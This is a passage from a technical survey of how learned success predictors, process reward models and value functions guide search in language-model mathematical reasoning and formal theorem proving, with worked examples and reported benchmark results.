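Whoever trains a success predictor can choose which policy writes the rollouts. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) calls that policy the prover and looks for the one that gives the most useful scores. Its main candidates are best-of-K provers, which write K solutions from a prefix and submit the best one. As with best-of-N, a perfect selector raises the chance of success from V, the generator's own chance, to 1 − (1 − V)^K.

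The table applies this to prefix A, which is sound but tedious, and prefix B, which contains a mistake. The third row is the Game of 24 position with 1, 6 and 6 left.

| Prefix | Generator alone | Best of 4 | Best of 32 | Best possible continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.59 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.97 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 1, 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Math-Shepherd's hard label for a prefix is 1 if any of eight sampled completions reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. A network trained on these labels therefore estimates the probability that at least one of eight completions is correct, which is the prefix's value under a best-of-8 policy with a perfect selector.

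The last column is nearly useless for ordinary written reasoning. A generator can always write that everything so far was wrong and start again, so almost every prefix has some continuation that ends in the right answer. In the Game of 24, moves can't be undone, so the best possible continuation does distinguish positions that can still reach 24 from those that can't.

Setlur and colleagues use a diagram to explain why a very strong prover makes a poor guide. The problem is to solve 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. The generator proposes a sensible elimination step and a false one, 10x + 9y = 25, and rarely succeeds from either. A very capable prover detects the false equation and reaches x = 1, y = 7 from both steps, so it gives them the same score. A middling prover succeeds only from the good step, so it gives that step a higher score.

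One way to score a step is by its progress, known in reinforcement learning as the advantage. Progress is the chance that the prover, the policy that completes the solution, succeeds after the step minus its chance before. Suppose a step raises the generator's own chance of success from 10% to 20%. Its progress is 0.10 if the generator is the prover. It rises to 0.25 with a moderately stronger prover, best-of-4 sampling from the generator, but falls to 0.03 with a much stronger one, best-of-32.

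The evaluators that predict this progress are process advantage verifiers (PAVs). During a beam search, a candidate's score is

$$V^{\text{generator}} + \alpha \times \text{progress}^{\text{prover}}$$

where α is a weight. In another of the paper's examples, a beam with room for two prefixes chooses among steps from two parents, whose values are 0.60 and 0.30. The best steps from the first parent lead to 0.70 and 0.55, and the best from the second leads to 0.50. Ranking by value keeps the two children of the first parent, although the step to 0.55 made things worse. With α = 0.5 and progress measured under the generator itself, the three scores are 0.75, 0.525 and 0.60, and the beam keeps one child of each parent.

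If the values were exact and the generator finished each solution alone, how a prefix reached a 50% chance of success would be irrelevant, and the beam would have given up a 55% chance for it. The bonus can still help if it keeps the beam varied, if the search will help the generator later, or if the value estimates contain errors. Setlur and colleagues found evidence of such errors. At every length they tested, the combined score was a better predictor of a partial solution's success than the learned value. No score can predict success better than an exact value, so the second network's estimates must have been correcting mistakes in the first's.

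The experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters as generators, and 500 MATH problems. Beam search with PAVs and a best-of-4 prover was about 10 points more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM for the two smaller generators and 8 points more accurate for the largest. It matched the ORM's best-of-128 accuracy with 5, 2 and 1.5 times less computation, in order of generator size. (One passage of the paper puts the savings at 5 to 10 times, but the abstract and the plotted results give the lower figures.)

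That comparison changes both the search method and the evaluator. Comparing PAVs with beam search guided by the generator's value alone tests the prover more directly, and PAVs needed about an eighth of the computation to match that baseline. PAVs also had an extra parameter to tune, α, although most settings between 0.2 and 0.6 helped.

Best-of-4 was the best prover for the 2-billion-parameter generator at every beam size, ahead of best-of-2, 8, 16 and 32. The largest generator did better with a PAV based on the 9-billion-parameter model than with one based on itself. All of these provers continue to the end of the solution, so the horizon is the same length for each. They differ in how many of the remaining difficulties they can overcome, and this changes the score.

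### Where the episode ends

Generators work under a limit on tokens or steps, so a prefix's value is the probability of reaching a correct answer before the limit. If only 20 more steps are allowed, the prefix that needs 30 has a value of 0, while the prefix that needs 5 keeps its value of 0.6, and the search should switch to it. Real solutions vary in length, so the limit usually rules out only some of them. If a third of the successful solutions from the first prefix fit within the limit, its value is 0.3, which is still below 0.6.

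The length limit on the rollouts that produced the labels sets the evaluator's horizon. Value-Guided Search treats an unfinished solution as a failure, so its scores depend on that limit. An evaluator of this kind will underrate prefixes that need long completions if the later search has a higher limit, and overrate them if the search has a lower one.

Leaving unfinished rollouts out of the data also changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose that of 100 rollouts from one prefix, 30 end correctly, 10 end wrongly and 60 hit the length limit. Counting the unfinished ones as failures gives a value of 0.30, and dropping them gives 0.75. A second prefix with 50 right answers, 50 wrong ones and none unfinished scores 0.50 under both rules, so a search prefers the second prefix if unfinished rollouts count as failures and the first if they are dropped. Dropping them suits a search that can let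 solutions run past the limit, provided that long solutions succeed about as often as short ones.

*Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) describes x1, an open system that combines MCTS with a learned value. Before retraining the value model, x1 removes every path that never reached an answer, because only finished paths received a reward. The distortion is probably smaller than in the example, because the labels on the remaining nodes are averages from the search, which can include estimates from branches that never finished.

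The horizon also ends when the answer is graded. If two prefixes both have a 60% chance of producing the right answer, they get the same score, even if one leads to a clear argument and the other to a confusing one. An undiscounted label also doesn't reflect how much computation it takes to reach the answer, so designers who care about this usually add a discount.

### Discounting by the number of steps left

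In x1, the value of a proposed step is the average of

$$\gamma^{\,n}\,r$$

over rollouts, where r is the reward for the final answer and n is the number of steps still to come after the proposed one. With γ = 1 and rewards of 1 and 0, this is the plain chance of success, and Besta and colleagues note that most of the literature makes that choice. The table shows what other choices do to the two prefixes.

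| γ | 90% chance, 30 steps left | 60% chance, 5 steps left | The search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | the 30-step prefix |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.57 | the 30-step prefix |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.46 | the 5-step prefix |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.35 | the 5-step prefix |

The order flips where γ²⁵ = 0.6/0.9, at γ ≈ 0.984. Even a discount factor of 0.95 halves the weight of a success every 13.5 steps.

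A discount can be read as a random limit on the number of steps. If the generator had a 5% chance of being stopped after each step, it would get through 30 more steps 21% of the time and 5 more steps 77% of the time, and the discounted scores would be the true chances of success. Without such interruptions, the search at γ = 0.95 gives up 30 percentage points of accuracy to save 25 steps.

Besta and colleagues give two reasons for discounting. It discourages redundant steps, which is a fair aim if computation is scarce, and it reduces reliance on distant rewards, which are harder to predict. But discounting the 90% for that uncertainty counts the same risk twice, because the 90% already includes every way the next 30 steps can go wrong. The second reason is stronger when the evaluator itself is inaccurate. In Setlur and colleagues' test, errors in predicting the final outcome fell as the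 generator wrote more of the solution, so early scores deserve less trust than late ones. However, discounting lowers distant scores but does not make them more accurate.

A discounted horizon also depends on how the system divides text into steps. If the same two solutions were divided into steps five times as long, the prefixes would be 6 steps and 1 step from the end. At γ = 0.95 their scores would be 0.66 and 0.57, and the search would keep the longer one again. Without a discount, the division into steps doesn't affect the scores.

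Discounting can even reward delay. Besta and colleagues describe a common design that pays +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the chance of success is p and every rollout takes n more steps, the value is then

$$\gamma^{\,n}\,(2p-1)$$

With rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the expected reward is negative when the probability of success p is below one half, and a longer delay moves the discounted score up towards zero. At γ = 0.95, a prefix with a 30% chance of success would score −0.31 with 5 steps left and −0.09 with 30 steps left, so the slower prefix would rank higher. With rewards of 1 and 0, the faster prefix would rank higher, as the designers intend.

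Setlur and colleagues tried a discount as a remedy for provers that are too strong. A strong prover can succeed after either a good step or a bad one, but it might need more steps after the bad one, in which case discounted progress would distinguish the two. They used progress scores as rewards to train the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a discounted prover with 9 billion parameters gave worse results than an undiscounted one with 2 billion. They suggest that the strong prover tends to ignore what the generator has written and begin its own solution, so it needs about the same number of steps after a good step as after a bad one, and discounting doesn't help tell them apart.

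### Reasoning distance

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, build distance into the label itself. They define the reasoning distance m of a prefix as the smallest number of further steps that the generator needs to reach the right answer. To estimate it, they take a completed search tree and measure the shortest correct path below that prefix. The value of a solution starts at 0 and changes with each step k:

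$$v_k = \max(v_{k-1}+w_k,\ 0), \qquad w_k = \frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1}\,(1-2r_k)$$

Here r_k is 0 if the tree contains a correct answer somewhere below the step and 1 if it doesn't, so the last bracket is either +1 or −1.

In a solution of four good steps, the distances after each step are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The first step adds 1/4. The second adds 0.75/3, which is also 1/4, and the last two add 1/4 each, so the values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In general, the label after k good steps out of K is k/K, the fraction of the path already covered.

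Suppose the two prefixes from the start of this section each have five steps written, all of them good, and the shortest paths to a correct answer take 30 and 5 more steps. Their labels are 5/35, or 0.14, and 5/10, or 0.5. The 90% and the 60% don't affect these labels, as long as the tree contains at least one right answer below each prefix. Training recovers some of that information, because the network averages over many similar prefixes and the tree will contain no right answer below some of them. Even so, the score measures how close a prefix is to finishing, and it favours short routes more strongly than a mild discount does.

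A bad step lowers the value, but not to zero. After two good steps out of four, the value is 0.5 and the distance is 2. If the third step is bad, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues keep the distance at 2, so the value falls by 0.5/3 to 0.33. That is higher than the 0.25 for a good first step. The high value does little harm when a search compares alternative third steps, because a good one scores 0.75, but it would mislead a search that compared prefixes of different lengths.

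A PRM trained on these labels reportedly beat one trained with Math-Shepherd's method. The methods differ in their distance weighting, but also in their label source, which is a guided tree search here and plain rollouts in Math-Shepherd, so the result doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

### Scoring states in formal proofs

Formal mathematics offers the clearest comparison between scoring by chance of success and scoring by distance. Lean and Metamath are programs that check proofs written in a strict formal language. A search usually works backwards from the theorem. Each step, often called a tactic, replaces a goal with simpler subgoals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The program rejects any step that doesn't apply, so every remaining state was reached by valid steps. A scorer that judged only whether steps were valid would give all these states the same score,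 so ranking them requires an estimate of the rest of the proof.

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, initially scored each goal by the generator's confidence in the steps already taken to reach it. Their Metamath prover, GPT-f, expanded the highest-scoring goals first. They then trained the same network to predict whether a search would prove a goal, using labels from earlier searches. Each of those searches expanded at most 128 goals, so a goal with a negative label was not proved within that budget but may still be provable.

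GPT-f multiplies the predictions for the subgoals that one step creates, because the proof needs all of them. Two subgoals with predicted chances of 0.8 and 0.7 each get a value of 0.56. The product leaves out the rest of the proof, so the 0.56 doesn't reflect a hopeless goal created by a step higher up.

After two rounds of training, the 774-million-parameter prover with a value function proved 47.2% of about 1,000 held-out theorems. The prover retrained on the newly found proofs but without a value function proved 43.2%.

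Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, also predict the chance of proving a goal, but their search multiplies these chances all the way up to the theorem, so it scores a whole plan by everything still left to prove. For simplicity, they assume that the chances are independent. They also penalize unresolved goals less than GPT-f does. A goal gets a label of 0 only if every step that the generator tried from it failed. A goal that the search visited often without settling gets the search's average estimate as its label.

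*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gives a more recent definition for proofs that a model writes from start to finish. The value is the probability of eventually producing a valid proof from a valid prefix, and it drops permanently to zero at the first error. The paper describes this value as growing steadily along an error-free prefix, which is true on average but not necessarily at every step. If the next step has a 60% chance of being valid, a value of 0.3 must rise to an average of 0.5 after a valid step. But a particular valid step can lead into a dead end and lower the chance of a proof.

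*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) replaced the chance of success with an estimate of the remaining proof length. Its network predicts which of 11 buckets a goal belongs to. Bucket 0 holds goals that the search never proved, whose proof length is treated as infinite. Bucket 1 holds goals with proofs of more than 20 steps, and buckets 2 to 10 hold progressively shorter proofs. The score is the average bucket, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities and scaled to run from 0 to 1.

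This works like a discount with a floor. If the 30-step and 5-step prefixes were goals in a proof, the first would have a 90% probability of bucket 1 and score 0.09, and the second would have a 60% probability of about bucket 8 and score roughly 0.48. They rank in the same order as with γ = 0.95. But proofs of 25 and 250 steps land in the same bucket, so the score stops falling with length beyond 20 steps.

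Changing the target made little difference. On held-out theorems from Lean's main library, Polu and colleagues proved 56.3% in one attempt with the length target and 55.6% with the success target. On the 244 competition problems in the validation half of miniF2F, the rates were 28.5% and 28.3%. Before training any value function, they had proved 46.7% of the library theorems. Some of the ten-point gain came from extra training on new proofs, but having a forward-looking score clearly mattered more than which one they used. Another reason they preferred the length target is that it steers later rounds of training towards shorter proofs.

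AlphaProof, a Lean prover from Google DeepMind, proved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with days of computation. It receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, and its value function estimates the sum of these rewards until the search finds a proof or times out, with no separate estimate of the chance of success (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A state that needs 8 more tactics has a value of −8. When a goal splits into independent subgoals, the value follows the longest branch. Subgoals that need 3, 5 and 8 tactics give −8 rather than the −16 from adding them up, so the score measures the depth of the remaining proof more than its total number of tactics.

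Failure enters this score only as a long series of −1s. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a large negative value can mean either that the proof has a long way to go or that it has reached a dead end. How strongly the value function prefers a safe route to a short one therefore depends on the timeout. Suppose that a failed attempt uses N tactics before it times out. The two prefixes then have values of

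$$-(0.9\times 30+0.1N) \quad\text{and}\quad -(0.6\times 5+0.4N)$$

With a timeout of N = 60, the 30-step prefix has a value of −33 and the 5-step prefix −27, so the search prefers the 5-step prefix. At N = 100 the values are −37 and −43, and it prefers the 30-step prefix. The values are equal at N = 80. A longer timeout increases the penalty for failure, which moves the ranking back towards the one an undiscounted success predictor would give.

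## How far ahead the scores can be trusted

A success predictor's nominal horizon is the end of the solution, but how well it predicts the outcome depends on the network, its training data and how far the text so far has already determined that outcome.

Scores inevitably lose some accuracy the further they are from the end of a solution. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, each step has a 5% chance of a fatal error, and an evaluator always detects a fatal error once it is in the text. After the last step, the correlation between its score and the outcome is 1. The correlation is 0.61 ten steps before the end and 0.40 fifteen steps before the end, because many solutions that are sound at those points fail later. No evaluator could do better in this example, because later errors can't be predicted from the prefix. A falling correlation is evidence of a weak evaluator only if it falls faster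 than this.

### Accuracy by distance from the answer

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) paired the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math generator with the PRM of the same family and size. It tested best-of-8 and several searches on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from grade-school arithmetic to the AIME. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the 23 sets and the total tokens it generated.

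| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, chosen by the last step's score | 72.7 | 82 |
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4 | 82 |
| Greedy step selection, 6 candidates | 71.6 | 56 |
| Greedy step selection, 20 candidates | 71.2 | 187 |
| Beam search, beam of 4 | 71.9 | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |
| Eight solutions with a perfect picker | 79.8 | 82 |

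Beam search and MCTS were statistically indistinguishable from best-of-8, but beam search generated about 2.5 times as many tokens and MCTS about 11 times as many. One problem set lowers the MCTS average. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, which is still a small gain for about 11 times as many tokens.

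The greedy rows are more informative about the scores. If the PRM ranked next steps well, more candidates would let it choose better steps. But going from 6 to 20 candidates tripled the tokens and slightly lowered accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues also built a method that keeps sampling next steps until the expected improvement in the score no longer justifies another sample. Its better version reached 71.4% accuracy.

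The seven-point gap between best-of-8 and the perfect picker overstates how often the PRM overlooks a correct solution, because eight attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right option by chance. The gap is 16 to 19 points on MMLU and two other multiple-choice sets, but four points on MATH and about one on GSM8K.

Cinquin and colleagues then measured how the PRM's score for a prefix correlates with whether the finished answer is correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM's training covered, than on the other sets, but about 30 steps from the end it was low on all of them. The drop outside the training data was uneven. For finished solutions, the correlation was 0.71 on MATH. On two sets that the PRM had not trained on, it was 0.31 for AQuA, which has algebra questions,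 and 0.70 for SVAMP, which has word problems.

They attribute the decline to poor credit assignment in the PRM's training, but the data fit other explanations equally well. A fall from 0.5 to 0.37 is gentler than the fall in the 20-step example, where the evaluator makes no errors. The two figures also come from different sets of solutions. The average solution had 9.7 steps, so only the longer ones have a prefix ten steps from the end, and those tend to come from harder problems.

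Qwen2.5-Math-PRM learned from judgements of whether steps are correct, so its label horizon is zero. The study is therefore good evidence that this PRM is a weak guide for tree search, but much weaker evidence about evaluators trained to predict eventual success.

*AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) plots scores from a model trained on outcomes, on a scale from −1 for a wrong answer to 1 for a right one. At the final step, the scores separate right from wrong solutions sharply. At intermediate steps, wrong solutions cluster near 0, and right ones form two peaks, near 0 and near 1. A score of 0 means an even chance of a right answer, so the model favors neither outcome for many partial solutions. Those scores may be accurate, but a search can't use them to choose between two partial solutions that both score 0.

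Correlation with the outcome can't distinguish an evaluator's mistakes from the uncertainty that remains in the problem. A better test compares the score with the success rate over many rollouts from the same prefix. *VinePPO* (2024) applies this test to the value network that PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains alongside the generator. The network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%, while estimates from a handful of rollouts were 70% to 90% accurate. For most of training, the network did little better than chance at identifying the best of several next steps.

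PPO's network also made larger errors at later steps, the reverse of what Cinquin and colleagues found. VinePPO suggests that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. The two results are compatible because the outcome is almost settled near the end of a solution, so even a crude score correlates with it but can still be far from the true success rate. PPO's network also has a harder task than an evaluator for a fixed generator, because the generator keeps changing while the network learns.

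### Predicting success early

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports much better early prediction. A simple classifier uses the geometry of the model's reasoning as it writes to predict whether a solution will be correct. Its AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. After the first 20% of a solution, AUROC was 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With the whole solution it was 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90, so for two of the three models the rest of the text added at most 0.02.

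*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.80 on GSM8K after 300 tokens, using a classifier based on how the model's uncertainty changes as it writes. The AUROC rises steadily with more tokens. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares 64-token windows along each solution and finds that those near the end predict correctness best on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU.

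These results are less useful for search than they look, because they pool solutions to different questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% success rate whatever the generator writes first, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. A classifier that only recognises easy questions reaches an AUROC of 0.90 before the generator has written a word. It cannot help choose between two prefixes for the same question, which is the only comparison a beam search makes.

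The scores in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* may reflect how hard a question is rather than whether a particular solution will succeed. The paper covers 86 questions with three solutions each, and for most questions all three were right or all three were wrong, so the data contain few cases in which one attempt at a question succeeds and another fails. Recognising a hard question early is still useful for other purposes, such as deciding how much computation to use or when to stop a coding agent that is heading for failure.

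### Wider searches with success predictors

Two of the OVM's developers have since published the clearest evidence against searching with it. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) ran beam searches with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators, and with an OVM and a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels as evaluators. They compared each search with plain repeated sampling and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

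The table shows the search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, on MATH problems of increasing difficulty, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. For the last row, the models were trained only on levels 1 to 4.

| Difficulty | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
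| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The search is ahead everywhere with one finished solution but behind everywhere with 32. It falls furthest behind on the harder problems, where search should help most. Even this comparison favours the search, because it counts only finished solutions and the search writes eight candidates for every step it keeps.

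Coverage does favour repeated sampling in another way, because independent solutions are more varied than the survivors of a beam search, and one correct solution among 32 is enough to count as a success. Coverage is the right measure when a proof checker or a set of tests can find the correct solution. When a learned model or a vote has to pick the answer, a search with lower coverage can still do better, because a larger share of its finished solutions may be correct.

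To find out why searches guided by the OVM failed, Yu and colleagues completed the candidates at each step several times and called a candidate valid if any of its completions reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the generator produced valid candidates at some step but the search kept none of them. In the remaining failures, the generator produced no valid candidate at some step.

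That figure probably overstates the evaluator's errors, since the test for validity is lenient. On MATH, a prefix counts as valid if any of 16 rollouts succeeds, so one with a 5% chance of success passes 56% of the time, and an accurate success predictor would be right to rank it low. Still, the gap appeared directly when the evaluator scored up to 256 candidate first steps. With more candidates, more problems had a valid one, but the number for which the evaluator kept a valid one barely rose and sometimes fell.

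### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

Picking the highest score favours the candidates the evaluator overrates most. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one is badly overrated. Searching harder for high scores then raises the scores without improving the solutions, which researchers call over-optimisation.

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) put a lower bound on how often this happens. They call a prefix viable if some continuation reaches the right answer and doomed otherwise. They model a prefix's score as its true value plus a bounded bias plus random noise, drawn separately for each prefix from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let g be the largest lead, in units of σ, that any viable prefix has over any doomed one before the noise is added.

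Now pick any cutoff a, also in units of σ. If the noise on every viable prefix stays below a, and the noise on at least one doomed prefix exceeds a + g, then that doomed prefix has the highest score. With N_v viable and N_d doomed candidates, a search that keeps one prefix therefore makes the wrong choice with probability at least

$$\Phi(a)^{N_v}\left[1-\Phi(a+g)^{N_d}\right]$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below x. The bound holds for every a, so the best version uses whichever a makes it largest.

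Suppose one viable prefix competes with seven doomed ones, its lead is one noise unit, and the cutoff is 0. The viable prefix's noise is below 0 half the time. Each doomed prefix's noise stays below 1 with probability 0.841, so at least one of the seven reaches 1 with probability 1 − 0.841⁷, or 0.70. The chance of a wrong choice is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35, and no other cutoff gives a noticeably better bound. If the lead is exactly one unit over each doomed prefix, the actual chance is about 61%. The scores still help, since choosing at random would be wrong 87.5% of the time.

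A greedy search can't return to a viable prefix after dropping the last one. If it faces the same odds at each of ten steps, it ends on a viable path with probability at most 0.65¹⁰, or 1.3%. Random choices would end on one about once in a billion attempts.

The bound also explains why extra candidates may not help. With one viable prefix among 63 doomed ones, a cutoff of 0.7 gives a bound of about 0.71, twice as high as before. A strong generator avoids this because a larger sample also contains more viable prefixes, but a weak one mostly adds doomed candidates, which fits the heavy losses Yu and colleagues measured on the hardest problems.

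Keeping more prefixes lowers the risk of dropping the viable one. A beam of two loses it only if at least two doomed prefixes outrank it, and for the eight candidates above the best bound falls from 0.35 to about 0.21, at a cutoff of about −0.5. With a beam of four, the bound falls to about 0.08, at a cutoff of about −1. Reductions this large depend on the noise being independent. If four of the doomed prefixes are near-copies of each other, an evaluator that overrates one will probably overrate all four, and they can fill a beam of four.

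Applying the same odds at all ten steps is too pessimistic about the later steps, because Joo and Klabjan let the noise shrink as solutions get longer, in line with Cinquin and colleagues' measurements. Joo and Klabjan's definition of "doomed" is also very strict for written reasoning, where a generator can nearly always start again. For ordinary mathematics, the result is therefore best read as applying to prefixes from which the generator almost never recovers.

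### Errors that grow with the square root of the length

Rohatgi and colleagues analyse systems that sample steps rather than always taking the one with the top score. The system picks each step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for it times its score. If the scores are exact values, the system samples successful solutions in proportion to the generator's probability of producing them.

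The example uses three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*. The generator picks each letter with equal probability, and an output succeeds if it contains no *c*. The true value of a prefix without a *c* is (2/3)ⁿ, where n is the number of letters remaining. The evaluator gets this right except for prefixes that end in *a*, which it overrates by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the system picks *a* 52.4% of the time and *b* 47.6% of the time, instead of 50% each.

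In 100 letters, that adds 2.4 to the expected number of a's, well within the normal spread of about 5. In 10,000 letters, it adds 238 against a spread of 50, and hardly any output looks like a fair sample. The excess grows in proportion to the length and the spread grows with its square root, so the ratio of excess to spread also grows with the square root of the length.

Every output in this example still succeeds, so a system that needs only one right answer is unaffected. But the outputs are less varied, which matters when they become training data or when a vote decides among them. If the errors instead favour prefixes that are more likely to fail, they also reduce accuracy, by up to 2εT/h. This bound grows in proportion to the number of selections.

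### Keeping prefixes that differ

Joo and Klabjan's remedy targets the near-copies. At each pruning step, their maximin search scores a whole set of prefixes at once and keeps the set with the highest

$$\sum_{i} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}K_{ij}}$$

where the sums run over the prefixes in the set, s is a prefix's score, and K measures how similar two prefixes are in the PRM's internal representation, from 0 to 1. They prove that the second term is the most by which the scores could be wrong in total, if similar prefixes have similar errors and B limits the size of the errors. The search therefore picks the set with the best guaranteed value, and the method needs no extra training.

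Suppose a search can keep two of three prefixes. Two are near-copies that score 0.90 and 0.88, and the third is quite different and scores 0.80. The search compares pairs by their total score minus a penalty. With B = 0.2, the near-copies get 1.78 − 0.2 × √4 = 1.38. The prefixes scoring 0.90 and 0.80 get 1.70 − 0.2 × √2, or about 1.42, so the search keeps those. With B = 0.1, it would keep the near-copies.

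Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. The table shows accuracy on the 500 MATH problems.

| Generator and budget | Best-of-N | Ordinary beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, N = 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, N = 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, N = 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
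| Phi-3.5-mini, N = 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Cinquin and colleagues found that ordinary beam search on PRM scores roughly ties with best-of-N or loses to it, while maximin search comes out ahead by 0.4 to 4.4 points. On GSM8K, the gains over ordinary beam search were below two points. The 17% to 35% average improvement reported in the abstract is relative and comes mostly from the AIME, where accuracy nearly doubled from 8.9% to 16.7%, or about two more problems out of 30.

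They also added artificial noise to the PRM's scores on 100 of the MATH problems. With a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. If the scores run from 0 to 1, that much noise should hide most of the differences between them, so both searches probably get most of their accuracy from the generator.

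### Random selection and backtracking

Yu and colleagues tried choosing prefixes at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to survive, instead of keeping the OVM's top choices. Each pruning step then kept at least one valid candidate more often, by about 2 points on GSM8K, 3 to 6 on MATH, and 5 to 12 on difficulty levels left out of training.

On MATH, the best setting was the most random one, a temperature of 10. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the top candidate is then only about 10% more likely to be drawn than the worst, so the choice is nearly random. It is striking that this beat the OVM's ranking, but the measure rewards variety. Keeping 8 of 64 candidates at random gives a varied set, and a single prefix with a small chance of success is enough to count. The paper doesn't report whether the full search then solved more problems.

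Randomness in the search can also depend on how closely a prefix resembles the evaluator's training data. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, replaced the OVM's single output with ten that agree on familiar prefixes and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The search draws a random mixture of the ten outputs, keeps the candidate that scores highest under it, and repeats with new mixtures until the beam is full. As a result, it sometimes keeps an unfamiliar prefix.

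On GSM8K with Mistral 7B, coverage with 16 solutions was 90.5% for the new method, 85.8% for ordinary OVM search and 90.8% for repeated sampling. The new method recovered nearly all the coverage that ordinary OVM search lost, but it did not beat repeated sampling. With 8 solutions it did, at 87.5% against 84.7%. With one solution, ordinary OVM search was the best of the three at 75.4%, against 67.8% for the new method, because caution lowers accuracy when there is room for only one prefix.

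Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for this kind of caution in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*. They prove that a standard search's total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of choices it makes, while the shortfall of a search that accounts for uncertainty grows more slowly. Their method estimates uncertainty by running the evaluator several times with random parts of the network switched off.

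VGB, the backtracking algorithm from Rohatgi and colleagues, chooses each move at random with probability proportional to its weight. The weight for erasing the last step is the current prefix's score, and the weight for adding a step is the generator's probability for that step times the new prefix's score.

Multiplying all the weights at a prefix by the generator's probability of writing that prefix doesn't change their proportions. The link between a prefix and its extension then has the same weight from both ends, namely the extension's probability times its score. In the long run, a random walk with this property visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished solution has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to its probability times its own score, and the scores of unfinished prefixes don't affect these proportions. If the scores of finished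 solutions are exact, the walk therefore samples those solutions in the right proportions even when the intermediate scores are wrong, as long as the errors stay within a fixed factor.

Those errors still affect how long the walk takes. For an output of H steps, the guarantee requires a number of moves that grows with H². A walk of that length ends on a finished solution only about once in H tries, so the total computation grows with H³, or with H² if the walk is modified. This is manageable for a ten-step solution but very large for one with thousands of tokens, unless each step is a large block of tokens.

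In the three-letter task with a trained evaluator, VGB's outputs stayed closer to the correct mixture than ordinary sampling did, and the gap grew with length. In the most realistic test, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of test-case lengths better, with an error of 70 against 92, and performed about the same on two other measures. None of the tasks involved mathematical reasoning.

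### Longer blocks

The simplest way to make fewer bad choices is to generate longer blocks of text between selections, so that each solution needs fewer of them. In the example with a 35% risk per selection, ten selections leave at most a 1.3% chance of staying on a viable path, and four leave at most 18%. Longer blocks also give the evaluator more text to judge. Value-Guided Search from Wang and colleagues, a rare case in which a success predictor made search clearly worthwhile, worked best with blocks so long that each solution needed at most four selections.

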